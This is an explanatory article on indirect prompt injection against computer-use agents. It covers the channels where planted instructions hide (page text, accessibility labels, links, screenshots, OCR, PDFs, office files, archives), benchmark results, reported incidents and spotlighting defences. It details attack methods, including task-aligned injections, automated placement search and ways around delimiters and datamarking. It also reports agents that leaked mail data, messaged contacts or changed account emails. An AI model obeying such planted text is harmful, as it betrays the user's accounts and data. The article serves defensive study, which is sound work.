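# Web pages, screenshots and downloaded files as untrusted data for computer-use agents

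## How can a web page give orders to an agent that operates a computer?

A computer-use agent is a program that operates a browser or a desktop through the same interface a person uses. A language model receives a picture or a text version of the screen, and the program clicks, types and scrolls as the model directs. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models that can do this, and people use them to fill in forms, test software and run errands on websites. Much of what appears on the screen comes from strangers, such as customer reviews on a shop's page, messages in an inbox or the text of a PDF. If the model treats a sentence in this material as an instruction, the stranger who wrote it has in effect given the agent an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

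### The loop

The model never touches the computer. An ordinary program around it, the runtime, does that, and the two take turns:

1. The runtime captures an observation. This may be a screenshot, the text of a page, the contents of a file, or the accessibility tree, which is the simplified list of labels and controls that browsers expose to screen readers.
2. The model reads the observation together with the user's request and the history of earlier steps.
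3. The model answers with a proposal, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down.
4. The runtime executes the proposal or refuses it, captures a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, explains that Claude, the company's model, only requests actions, and the developer's own application runs them. OpenAI's current guide divides the work the same way. It warns that the interface marks a call as "completed" once the model has finished writing it, before the application has run it and anything has happened on the screen.

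Three details of the loop matter for security. First, the history grows with each step, so a sentence the agent read on a forum at step three can still be in the model's input at step nine, when the user's bank is open. Second, the model can propose several actions in one answer, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. One batch can complete a whole transaction, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask for confirmation before each action in the batch. Third, the simplest loop ends when the model stops proposing actions. Anthropic's sample code treats an answer without an action as a finished task, so the model's interpretation of the last screen determines whether the task counts as done.

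### Why the model has no line between instruction and data

By comparison, when an accounting program imports an invoice file, its parser converts the characters in the total field into a number or reports an error. The programmer's code determines what happens next. If somebody typed a paragraph of commands into that field, the program would reject it as a bad number.

Engineers have sometimes failed to keep commands separate from data, but they have usually found a fix. The old telephone network carried its control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the handset. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this remained a problem until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw called SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form.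 Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer fixes the command in advance and the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value. Operating systems block other attacks by marking regions of memory as either writable or executable, a protection that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says agents lack. These fixes all work because the machine handles commands and data differently, and an engineer can control which way it handles each input.

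A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It takes in one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text or image, and predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the user's request, the history and the web page. As David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and that line can influence the output in the same way as the recruiter's question.

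Developers use special markers to separate the user's words from the output of tools, and they train the model to rank the two so that it treats text from a tool as information and not as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those markers determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different markers and trained a small classifier, a probe, to recover the marker from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent on the probe for "reasoning". They scored 83 per cent with all the markers removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation marked as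 the user's words. The style of the text affected the score more than the markers did, and anybody can imitate that style without control of the markers, which only the developer has.

One conversation in one small model is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file through injected text. The success rate was 2 per cent where the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70 per cent where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a further experiment supports a causal reading. When they rephrased text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping its argument but removing its style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

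*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into one shared space of vectors with no enforced separation. The theorem does not estimate how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model, which could be rarely. It also does not rule out perfect prevention in models that enforce a separation. Ordinary computers also keep code and data in one memory, as the paper notes, and they became defensible once hardware and operating systems enforced a separation from outside the running program.

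### Where the attack came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were pasting untrusted text into prompts beside their own instructions. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text where a model will later retrieve it and the victim is someone else. The researchers hid instructions in the source of a web page and opened it in Microsoft's Edge browser, whose Bing Chat sidebar could read the current tab. In one session, the chatbot persuaded a test user, who was playing a journalist, to give a name, then urged him to follow a link built from it. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues concluded that for such a system, processing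 untrusted text is much like running a stranger's code.

Bing Chat could search and write links, but a computer-use agent has a mouse, a keyboard and often access to the user's open accounts. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a desktop and several replica websites where the attacker can write only where any visitor could, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. When agents had to navigate the whole task themselves, the attacks succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 50 per cent with its successor, Opus 4.6. The conditions were deliberately unfavourable, since the planted text always matched the subject of the user's task, and newer models have replaced both Opus versions. Anthropic still warns in its current guide that Claude sometimes follows commands in webpages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

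Cross-site scripting is the closest equivalent on the ordinary web. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, a careless site serves the comment as part of its page, and every visitor's browser runs the script with the site's privileges. As in prompt injection, a stranger writes on a site the victim trusts, and the victim's own software does the damage. The two attacks differ in how they can be prevented. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, explains that HTML mixes content with control instructions, and that a few special characters, such as the angle brackets around a tag, mark the control part. A site can therefore neutralise those characters in every comment it displays. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) points out that cross-site scripting exploits the syntax of code, whereas prompt injection works through the meaning of ordinary language.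 No special character turns an English sentence into an order, so a site or a runtime cannot block prompt injection in this way.

This is why David C calls the comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection dangerous: it leads developers to wait for a cure like the parameterised query. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to use ordinary, deterministic code to limit what the model can do.

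### The rule in four parts

One way to draw that limit is a rule about untrusted content, meaning anything in an observation that someone other than the user or the system's trusted operator could have written. Such content may inform what the agent proposes to do. It may not do any of four other things:

- **Grant authority.** Authority is permission for a particular action, and it derives from the user's request and the policy.
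- **Change policy.** The policy is the set of rules, fixed by user or operator, under which the runtime allows an action, refuses it or holds it for confirmation.
- **Supply credentials.** The agent acts only under logins, keys and passwords that the user or operator chose for it.
- **Prove that the task is done.** A message on a page is a reason to go and check.

The rule forbids nothing unless "inform" has an exact meaning. Let *A*(*R*, *P*) be the set of actions that the request *R* and the policy *P* permit. Content may affect which of these actions the model proposes, but it may not change the set, so it is not an argument of *A*. In a thought experiment that replaces every word on the page, the set of permitted actions must stay the same.

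An action here includes its values. Paying 2,480 euros into an account that the company has on file is a different action from paying the same amount into an account named on a web page, and a request can permit one without the other. Content may therefore supply only the values that the request and policy leave open. If a runtime checked only that the agent was using the "pay" function, a page could supply the recipient, which would defeat the rule.

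The rule lets an agent follow some of the instructions it finds. A user who asks an agent to set up a program according to its manual wants the agent to follow the manual. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, treats this as a real need and compares it to a browser, which loads scripts from elsewhere but limits what they can access. Under the rule, the manual can influence which permitted steps the agent takes, but it cannot add to them. The rule also does not protect the user from every lie. A false product description can still lead the agent to buy the worse of two items if the user allowed either.

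Several recent sources contain parts of this view. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and says that external content cannot expand permissions by itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the mature solution as one in which a model can read untrusted content for information, but that content cannot alter goals, permissions or tool policies. OpenAI's guide comes closest to covering all four parts. It tells developers that on-screen text neither counts as permission nor overrides the user's request, and that they should check what actually happened as well as the model's final answer. It also advises developers to keep passwords out of page text and screenshots. This advice protects the user's logins from the page, whereas the rule also covers logins that the page offers to the agent.

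### Mira's invoice

Suppose Mira asks her agent to download a supplier's March invoice from the supplier's portal, check it against purchase order 4471 for 2,480 euros, and pay it. Her company keeps the supplier's bank account on file and requires her to confirm each payment. Such a policy is common. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use*, for example, lists financial transactions among the actions that an agent should always ask the user to confirm immediately beforehand. While doing the task, the agent comes across five pieces of text.

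| What the agent meets | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A comment on the portal: the finance director has approved a new bank account | Whether content can grant authority |
| A hidden line in the PDF: payments under 5,000 euros need no confirmation | Whether content can change policy |
| A pop-up that offers a shared login | Whether content can supply credentials |
| A banner: payment received | Whether content can prove that the task is done |
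| The invoice's real total | Whether content can still inform a proposal |

The comment might be true, since suppliers do change banks and directors do approve such changes. Under the rule, the agent does not have to judge this, because whether a portal comment can authorise a payment does not depend on the comment's truth or its author's honesty. The agent may tell Mira about the comment, and she can ring the director. The runtime therefore does not have to detect malice, which would be hard even for a person who had only the text.

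The hidden line reaches the model through one of many channels that a human reader does not see. It would apply to this payment, since 2,480 is less than 5,000, and would remove Mira's only chance to notice a wrong account number. If the requirement to confirm exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the hidden line competes with it as text in the same sequence. If the runtime enforces the requirement in its own code, the payment still waits for Mira even when the model fully accepts the hidden line.

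The shared login is dangerous because the agent would be working in an account that somebody else controls, and that person could see anything it typed or uploaded there. The danger is less obvious because nobody is asking the agent to give anything away.

If the banner appears before the agent has paid, the agent may stop and leave the invoice open; if it appears after a payment to the wrong account, it hides the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and recommends prompting it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result. That catches a click that missed its button, but not a false banner, because the banner also appears in the screenshot. The payment record at Mira's bank would be a better check, because the people who write the portal's pages cannot edit it.

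The agent does have to use the total. If it is 2,480 euros, the agent has reason to propose the payment, and otherwise it has reason to stop and ask Mira. A system that kept all untrusted content away from every decision would be safe from the first four texts but could not do the job. Some designs come close to this separation by using different models for reading and planning. The total and the hidden line are in the same PDF, so a trust label on the file would apply to both. Mira's task requires a total to compare with her purchase order, but not the supplier's opinion on when she should confirm a payment.

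## Where can instructions hide in a page, a screenshot or a file?

The hidden line in Mira's invoice can reach the model because an agent receives a document through separate channels: text, lists of controls and images. Each channel includes some things that a reader never sees and omits others that a reader relies on. An attacker needs a channel that they can write to and the agent reads, ideally one the user does not look at. The channel also matters for defence, since a filter that checks a page's text will miss an instruction inside a photograph.

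### Page text and accessibility labels

A browser draws each page from the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of elements that contains the page's text and links. Styling rules determine whether and where each element appears. Many agents read text from this tree because text takes less computation to process than images and lets the agent identify the exact element to click. The tree contains much more than the screen shows, such as menus that open only on a click, image descriptions, developers' notes, and paragraphs that a styling rule hides.

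How much hidden text reaches the model depends on how the runtime extracts text from the page. Browser JavaScript commonly reads an element's text through one of two properties. `textContent` returns all the text inside the element, while `innerText` leaves out text that the page's styling has set not to display. Neither checks the text's colour or position, so both return white text on a white page and text placed beyond the edge of the screen. Legitimate pages also hide text in these ways, for example to give blind visitors extra explanations through a screen reader, so a runtime cannot treat all invisible text as an attack.

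A site's owner can write anything into the DOM, but visitors usually cannot hide text there because most forums strip styling from comments. E-mail senders can hide text more easily because they write the HTML themselves. In 2025 the security firm Radware hid commands in the HTML of an e-mail, and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode sent names and addresses from the user's Gmail to an outside server. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* adds that Google Drive, Outlook and Teams could carry the same attack because they also pass structured text to the agent. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes a smaller test by Forcepoint in which hidden text in an e-mail changed an AI-written summary without any sign to the reader. Forcepoint ran its summariser without safeguards, so the test shows that the attack can work but does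 not measure the risk in commercial mail products.

Instructions can hide in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several that display nothing, yet a model still receives them as input. Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, a round-up of flaws that one security researcher disclosed in August 2025, includes a case in which a bug report addressed to Jules, Google's coding agent, contained such characters but looked innocuous to a person. This is one of the easier channels to close, because a runtime can delete the characters before the model sees them, though this breaks a few legitimate uses such as some flag emoji.

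The accessibility tree, which the browser derives from the DOM, is a second text channel. It gives each control a role, such as "button", and a name. A developer can set a label in the code that overrides a button's visible text, so a button that displays "Back" can reach the agent as "Download invoice". Only someone who controls the page's markup can do that, but ordinary users also add text to the tree when they choose a display name or describe an image they post. The tree also omits most of the visual context, so the agent may lose the border and position that help a person recognize a box as an advertisement.

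Instructions can also hide in a link's address, because agents often receive the address and it can contain extra words that the server ignores. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents from researchers at Meta, compared instructions inside a link's address with instructions in the open text of a post. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the link diverted the agent from the user's task in 62 per cent of cases and the open text in 24 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model can disregard the open text more easily because it reveals the attacker's goal at once.

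The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much the channel matters. Links diverted the model, which worked from screenshots, in 81 per cent of cases, but it never completed the attacker's goal that way. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the screenshot did not show the whole address, so the model followed the link without seeing the rest of the instruction.

### Screenshots and text recognition

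A screenshot shows roughly what a person sees, so it leaves out invisible DOM text and misleading labels. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *VPI-Bench*, a benchmark of visible attacks, that attacks based on HTML alone fail against agents that rely on the rendered image. But anyone who can put words or pictures on the screen can put instructions in the screenshot. On a desktop, that includes the sender of a chat message whose notification appears over another window, so a screenshot of a bank's page can contain a stranger's text even if the page itself doesn't.

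The model and the person can also perceive the same image differently. A person overlooks pale grey letters on white, or a line of fine print, while the model receives the pixel values and may read them. The difference is larger when a system shrinks the image before the model receives it, as many do. Shrinking computes each new pixel from several old ones, so an attacker who knows the method can prepare a picture in which words appear only after the reduction. Trail of Bits' *prompt injection*, a collection of posts by the security firm, lists Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and the agent Genspark among the production systems on which this worked. Because the user cannot see the words in the original picture, a runtime that keeps a record for review should store the reduced image that the model received.

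Pixel perturbations are small changes to many pixels, computed to push the model towards a particular output while a person still sees an ordinary picture. Cao and colleagues cite WebInject, which adds such changes as the page renders to make a web agent take an action of the attacker's choice. Evtimov and colleagues cite a product photograph with an imperceptible change that made agents prefer to order that product. A text filter would miss both attacks because the perturbations contain no words. These attacks are harder to carry out, however. Evtimov and colleagues object that the photograph attack assumes full knowledge of the agent, which is unrealistic when most web agents are closed products. Cao and colleagues also note that WebInject covers only a single step.

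Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters. Some agents use it on screenshots, and document tools use it on scanned pages. The output is a plain string without colour, size or surroundings, so the slogan on a mug in a product photograph can appear next to the price as if both belonged to the page. OCR can also pick up faint text that a person misses, or misread a digit in an invoice total. In *meta ai indirect prompt injection*, the individual researcher elvec1o reported that Meta AI acted on text in a shared image, and advised developers to treat recognised text as untrusted. This is a single report, but the advice follows from how OCR works, since it copies whatever text the image contains.

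### Comments, reviews, advertisements and pop-ups

An attacker does not always need to hide instructions, because a user who has delegated a task is usually not watching the screen, and visible text reaches the agent whichever channel it uses. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in comments, reviews and advertisements and tested four agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. Text worked against both agents that parse the DOM and agents that read screenshots, and pictures of text worked against agents that use vision.

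Shapira and colleagues' main contribution is what they call a task-aligned injection, an instruction written as help with the user's own task. An example is a notice that the current version of a website is out of date and that a complete analysis requires another site. Earlier attacks often told the model to ignore its previous instructions, which is easy to recognise. The method worked especially well with open-ended requests such as "summarize the content", where the agent plans its own steps and can add the injected one.

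The researchers built nine types of attack, including switching on the camera, extracting passwords and posting in the user's name, and report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent. They chose attacks to fit each kind of agent and assumed that nobody supervised it, so the rates show what a capable attacker can achieve, not how often an agent on the open web would fail. The damage also depended on where the agent ran, because an extension in the user's own browser inherits logged-in accounts and any camera permission the user once gave a site, while an agent in a remote, isolated browser starts without them.

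Other experiments support the idea that an instruction works better when it fits the task. Cao and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an inbox with a malicious e-mail. The model began the attacker's task in 97 per cent of cases when the user had asked it to reply to e-mails, but in only 17 per cent when the user had asked for a summary. Replying involves writing and sending, so an instruction to send something looks like part of the task. Evtimov and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet began the attacker's task in 50 per cent of cases when the planted text mentioned the user's goal and in 32 per cent when it did not. This weakens any defence that looks for suspicious wording, because the most effective text resembles ordinary advice.

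Attackers also imitate sources that an agent is likely to obey. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its AI browser, Comet, before launch, and the engineers extracted private Gmail data with four techniques that used fake security mechanisms, system instructions and user requests. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) attributes the flaws to a design that did not treat external content as untrusted input.

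Attackers can even automate the choice of where to hide an instruction. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026) built a program that runs the target agent on a harmless task, records which parts of each page the agent attends to, and ranks them. The program then writes an instruction for the most promising place and revises it after each failure. It found 44 attacks on four web applications, and three of those attacks crossed from one application to another. To find an attack, the attacker must watch the traffic between their own copy of the agent and its model, but using the attack takes only an ordinary account that can post comments or messages. A site cannot protect visiting agents by guarding only its comment box, because an agent may attend more to a profile page.

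### PDFs, office documents and archives

A PDF stores instructions for drawing shapes on a page. For most text, it also stores a table that maps each shape to a character so that people can search and copy. The table doesn't have to match what the page displays, so an invoice can show a total of 2,480 euros while a text extractor returns 24,800. Scanned documents often have a useful invisible layer of recognised text over the picture, so a program that only checks whether a file contains invisible text could not distinguish a hidden line in Mira's PDF from this ordinary layer.

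A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of smaller files. Besides the visible page, these can hold comments, speaker notes, hidden rows, the author's name and text deleted with change tracking on. A person who prints the document may see none of this extra content. Whether the model sees it depends on the software that converts the file for the model, and developers seldom choose a converter with this in mind. Anyone who created or edited the file can put instructions in any of these places.

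A document can reach an agent without the user opening it. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity in which someone shared a manipulated file to a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, without mentioning the file, the model searched for access keys and sent them to an external server.

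Archives and file names are easy to overlook because people think of them as containers. The sender chooses a file's name, and the agent reads it in every listing of that folder. The name can hold a full sentence, and invisible characters in it can make a program look like a document. An archive also stores names and comments for the files inside it, which the agent may read before extracting anything. A badly written extraction program will follow a path in one of these names and write the file outside the folder the user chose.

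Other small fields can carry instructions too. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes GitHub bug reports that acted as commands to coding agents, and lists calendar invitations, Slack messages and code comments as possible carriers. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* adds shared contacts and location pins, which the self-hosted agent OpenClaw passed to its model without marking them as untrusted. Bansal summarises other teams' findings, so this evidence is second-hand.

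### When the agent opens, converts or runs a file

If an agent only reads a file's text, the worst immediate result is that it proposes a bad action, which the runtime can still refuse. But if another program handles the file, such as a converter, that program has to interpret the attacker's bytes, and a flaw in it can let the attacker take control of it. Some converters also fetch remote images linked in the document, which tells the attacker that somebody has opened it.

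Opening a file in its normal application can do more than display it. A spreadsheet program recalculates formulas, a browser runs the scripts in a saved web page, and a word processor may offer to run macros, which are small programs inside a document. Even in a plain table, a spreadsheet program may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The agent proposes a single action, "open this file", and the runtime does not check what the application does as a result.

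When the agent executes a file, the content runs as a program with all the access of the account that runs it, so the attacker no longer needs to persuade the model. This is the clearest violation of the rule that content may inform but not command, because the stranger's text takes effect without the model first proposing an action. A runtime should ask for separate permission to read, open and execute files. It should also convert files in an isolated environment without network access or the user's logins.

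A 2026 case shows how an agent can go from reading an instruction to executing it without any request from the user. Salt Labs, a security research group, tested the agent Manus with its Gmail connection. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, published in October, the researchers first sent an e-mail with a hidden instruction. Manus flagged the e-mail as malicious and told the owner, but the researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it.

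Salt Labs then encoded harmless code in an unusual form that the safeguards did not recognise. Manus apparently tried to decode the e-mail to display it, and the decoding step ran the code on a server. The owner received the warning only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and states that it no longer works. Because the payload was harmless, the test does not show how far a real attacker would have got. It does show that a check on what text looks like can miss an attack that a runtime could easily have stopped by refusing to run code from an e-mail.

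### Marks that record where a file came from

Operating systems already label files from the internet so that programs can handle them more cautiously. When a browser on Windows saves a download, it attaches the Mark of the Web, which records a security zone (zone 3 means the internet) and often the download address. Windows stores the mark beside the file's contents, in an NTFS alternate data stream, so the document itself does not change. Windows can warn before it runs a marked program, Word opens marked documents in a restricted, read-only mode, and since 2022 Office has blocked macros in marked files by default. Apple's macOS attaches a similar quarantine attribute.

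The mark is fragile because every program that handles the file has to preserve it. USB sticks often use file systems that can't store the mark, so a file copied to one loses it. Some archive programs don't copy the mark from an archive to the files they extract. Until a Windows update in late 2022, files inside a downloaded disk image also lacked it. Command-line download tools generally don't write the mark, and a user can remove it with one click in the file's properties.

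Agents can also lose track of where a file came from. A runtime often downloads files through a script instead of a browser, so the files never receive an origin mark. If it converts a marked PDF to text, the new text file has no recorded origin. If the model copies a paragraph from a marked document into its own notes, the paragraph looks like the agent's work. A runtime that relies on origin should therefore keep its own record outside the file, copy that record to everything it derives from the file, and treat files without a mark as having an unknown origin.

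Even a perfect mark records only where a file came from. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error responses containing instructions for AI agents to provide the computer's login name, their operating instructions and other details. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the connection used a valid certificate for the company's domain. The company confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a measure against automated abuse, and promised to stop.

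An agent that trusted everything from its user's own cloud provider would have treated these requests as legitimate. The developer supplied none of the data, and nothing The Hacker News reviewed shows that any agent supplied any. Under the rule, even a genuine reply to a cloud query is content, so it cannot permit the agent to disclose its instructions.

### Comparing two channels

Hidden text usually exists in only one channel, so a runtime can look for it by comparing two. For Mira's invoice, it could compare the text extracted from the PDF with the text OCR reads from an image of the rendered page. The line about confirmations would appear only in the extracted text, as would a false total. The runtime could then drop the line, or stop and show Mira the difference. An attacker can defeat this check by making the text visible, but then Mira might see it too.

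Comparing the DOM text with the text in the screenshot doesn't catch a visible attack, such as a malicious review, because the review appears in both. It doesn't catch pixel perturbations either, since they contain no words to compare. It also produces false alarms, because the two often differ for harmless reasons, such as collapsed menus, image descriptions, OCR errors and advertisements that are only pictures and have no matching text in the DOM. A strict comparison would stop on many normal pages, while a loose one could miss a short malicious instruction. The method works better for an invoice, where the total should match exactly, than for a news site.

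A source can also send agents something different from what it sends people through either channel. Alibaba Cloud's responses contained the instructions only when the request carried the tool's exact identifying string. Requests with a slightly different string got ordinary errors. A person who repeated the query with another program could have seen nothing wrong.

Giving the model a second channel does not ensure that the two are compared. In the WASP tests, GPT-4o began the attacker's task in 32 per cent of cases when it received only the accessibility tree, and in 43 per cent when it also received a screenshot with numbered labels. This is only one pair of figures from one model, but Shapira and colleagues also warn that agents with several channels have a broader attack surface. Liao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often with accessibility trees than with screenshots,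 but that the trees could also make agents worse at the user's own task. Ordinary code has to compare the channels, because it does not follow instructions in the content it processes, and the runtime has to take any mismatch into account when deciding which actions to allow. Designs that fix the agent's plan in advance can apply the same check to the element they are about to click.

### Attacks begun and attacks completed

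Most studies of these attacks report both how often an agent attempts the attacker's task and how often it completes it. An agent may, for example, open the account settings as the attacker intended but then click the wrong button. The two rates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues, tests agents with instructions placed in posts and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can do only what a normal user can. The 84 tests combine 21 attacker goals with harmless requests. In one, the user asked the agent to upvote a post, and the agent changed the e-mail address on the user's account to the attacker's. A program checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and a language model judged whether the agent had started on it. Across models from 2024 and early 2025, agents began the attacker's task in 16 to 86 per cent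 of cases and completed it in 0 to 17 per cent. The published version describes this gap as "security by incompetence".

Later papers sometimes miss the distinction between attacks begun and attacks completed. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates" of 16 to 86 per cent, although these are the figures for attacks begun. They overstate how often accounts were taken over, but they give the right impression of whether agents can tell a stranger's instructions from the user's. Attempts are also the better guide to the future, since a more capable model is more likely to complete an attack it begins.

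RedTeamCUA, the desktop benchmark by Liao and colleagues, pairs nine everyday requests, such as installing software according to a forum post, with 24 harmful goals. Each pair comes in four versions, for 864 cases in total. Most tests start the agent on the page with the planted text, so that poor navigation is not mistaken for resistance. GPT-4o began the harmful task in 92.5 per cent of cases and completed it in 66.2 per cent. Operator had the lowest rates, at 14.1 and 7.6 per cent. The benchmark counted an attack as failed whenever Operator asked the user to confirm a harmful step, which assumes an attentive user. With a simulated user who approves everything, completed attacks rose to 30.9 per cent.

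VPI-Bench has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an e-mail service. The malicious text appears in a pop-up on the first three and in messages on the other two. Three language models voted on whether the agent had begun and completed each attack, and agreed with human judges in 98 and 95 per cent of cases respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 51 per cent of the attacks on Messenger, which is the figure often quoted for computer-use agents, but only about 23 cases use that platform. The same model completed no attacks on the BBC pages, where a pop-up asking for access to files was largely unrelated to the request to summarise the news. The 100 per cent figure for browser-use agents comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Amazon.

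| Test | Model and release | Attacks begun | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| WASP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| RedTeamCUA | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| RedTeamCUA | Operator (January 2025) | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| VPI-Bench, Messenger | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), computer use | 53.9% | 51.3% |
| VPI-Bench, Amazon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100% | 100% |
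| VPI-Bench, Booking.com | GPT-5 (August 2025), browser use | 100% | 84.2% |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. RedTeamCUA counts an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs, while VPI-Bench averages three runs, so the same agent would have a higher attack success rate in RedTeamCUA. The tests also assume attackers with different powers. Evtimov and colleagues consider pop-ups on other people's websites unrealistic for most attackers, while Cao and colleagues argue that sellers and advertisers can place such content legitimately. If Evtimov and colleagues are right, VPI-Bench's figures for e-mail and Messenger are more relevant than its other figures, because anybody can send a message.

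Some attacks on older agents failed because the agent was not capable enough to carry them out, but newer models have largely lost this protection. Liao and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 in end-to-end tests, using 50 cases that had worked especially well against earlier agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the planted text in 15 of these cases and failed to finish the attack in 7 more. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had three such failures in 46 cases. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had none, and whenever an attack failed, the model had recognised it.

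Demonstrations on commercial products in 2026 support this, although they do not give rates. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity presented a test in which it asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the newsletter's page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp and message every contact. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers found more than 20 security problems in browser agents from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected. In November, The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page reported that the security firm NebuSec had used a single web page to extract private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without triggering a request for approval. Meta has since fixed the weaknesses. Both attacks succeeded against the whole product, including any filters and confirmations the company had added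 around the model.

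## Can training and filters make an agent ignore instructions in content?

Developers have tried four ways to stop models from following instructions planted in content: marking untrusted text in the prompt, training the model to give such text less weight, putting a separate detector in front of the model, and changing the form in which the text arrives, for example by turning it into a picture. Each method makes an agent less likely to act on a planted instruction, but the measured reduction depends on the test. A defence that stops a fixed collection of attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it and can try again.

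### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The easiest method to adopt is spotlighting, which alters a document before it enters the prompt and needs no change to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the developer's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking marks the text throughout by replacing every space with a special character, so a line of Mira's invoice would read "total^due^2,480^euros". Encoding converts the document into another notation, such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

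The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with one keyword, and gave them to three OpenAI models, the newest from June 2023. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack worked about half the time or more. A warning in the instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also lowered the model's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks, which datamarking did not, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding the text. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

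The attack in this test was simple, and Hines and colleagues counted it as successful only if the keyword took over the whole answer. An agent that did both the user's task and the attacker's would therefore pass. The researchers report the same trends with a looser count, but neither count involves an agent that can click or pay.

An attacker who learns the developer's prompt can write the closing delimiter and continue outside the marked area. The attacker can also write a sentence without spaces, which simple datamarking leaves unmarked. If the runtime encodes text with an easy letter-substitution cipher, the attacker can write gibberish that the cipher turns into a plain command. Researchers therefore advise developers to choose a new random marker for each request and place it at random positions. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the attacker guesses it with probability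 1/*N*^*k*, which is about one in 300 million for five characters from a set of 50.

A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model still has to follow it, and why it does so is unclear. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's models, describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an e-mail. It worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to treat them as commands. If that is the explanation, the method disrupts familiar wording more than it teaches the model which instructions to follow, and an attacker can look for wording that still works. The method also can't be used by an agent that works from screenshots, because it has no text to mark.

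### Training the model to rank its sources

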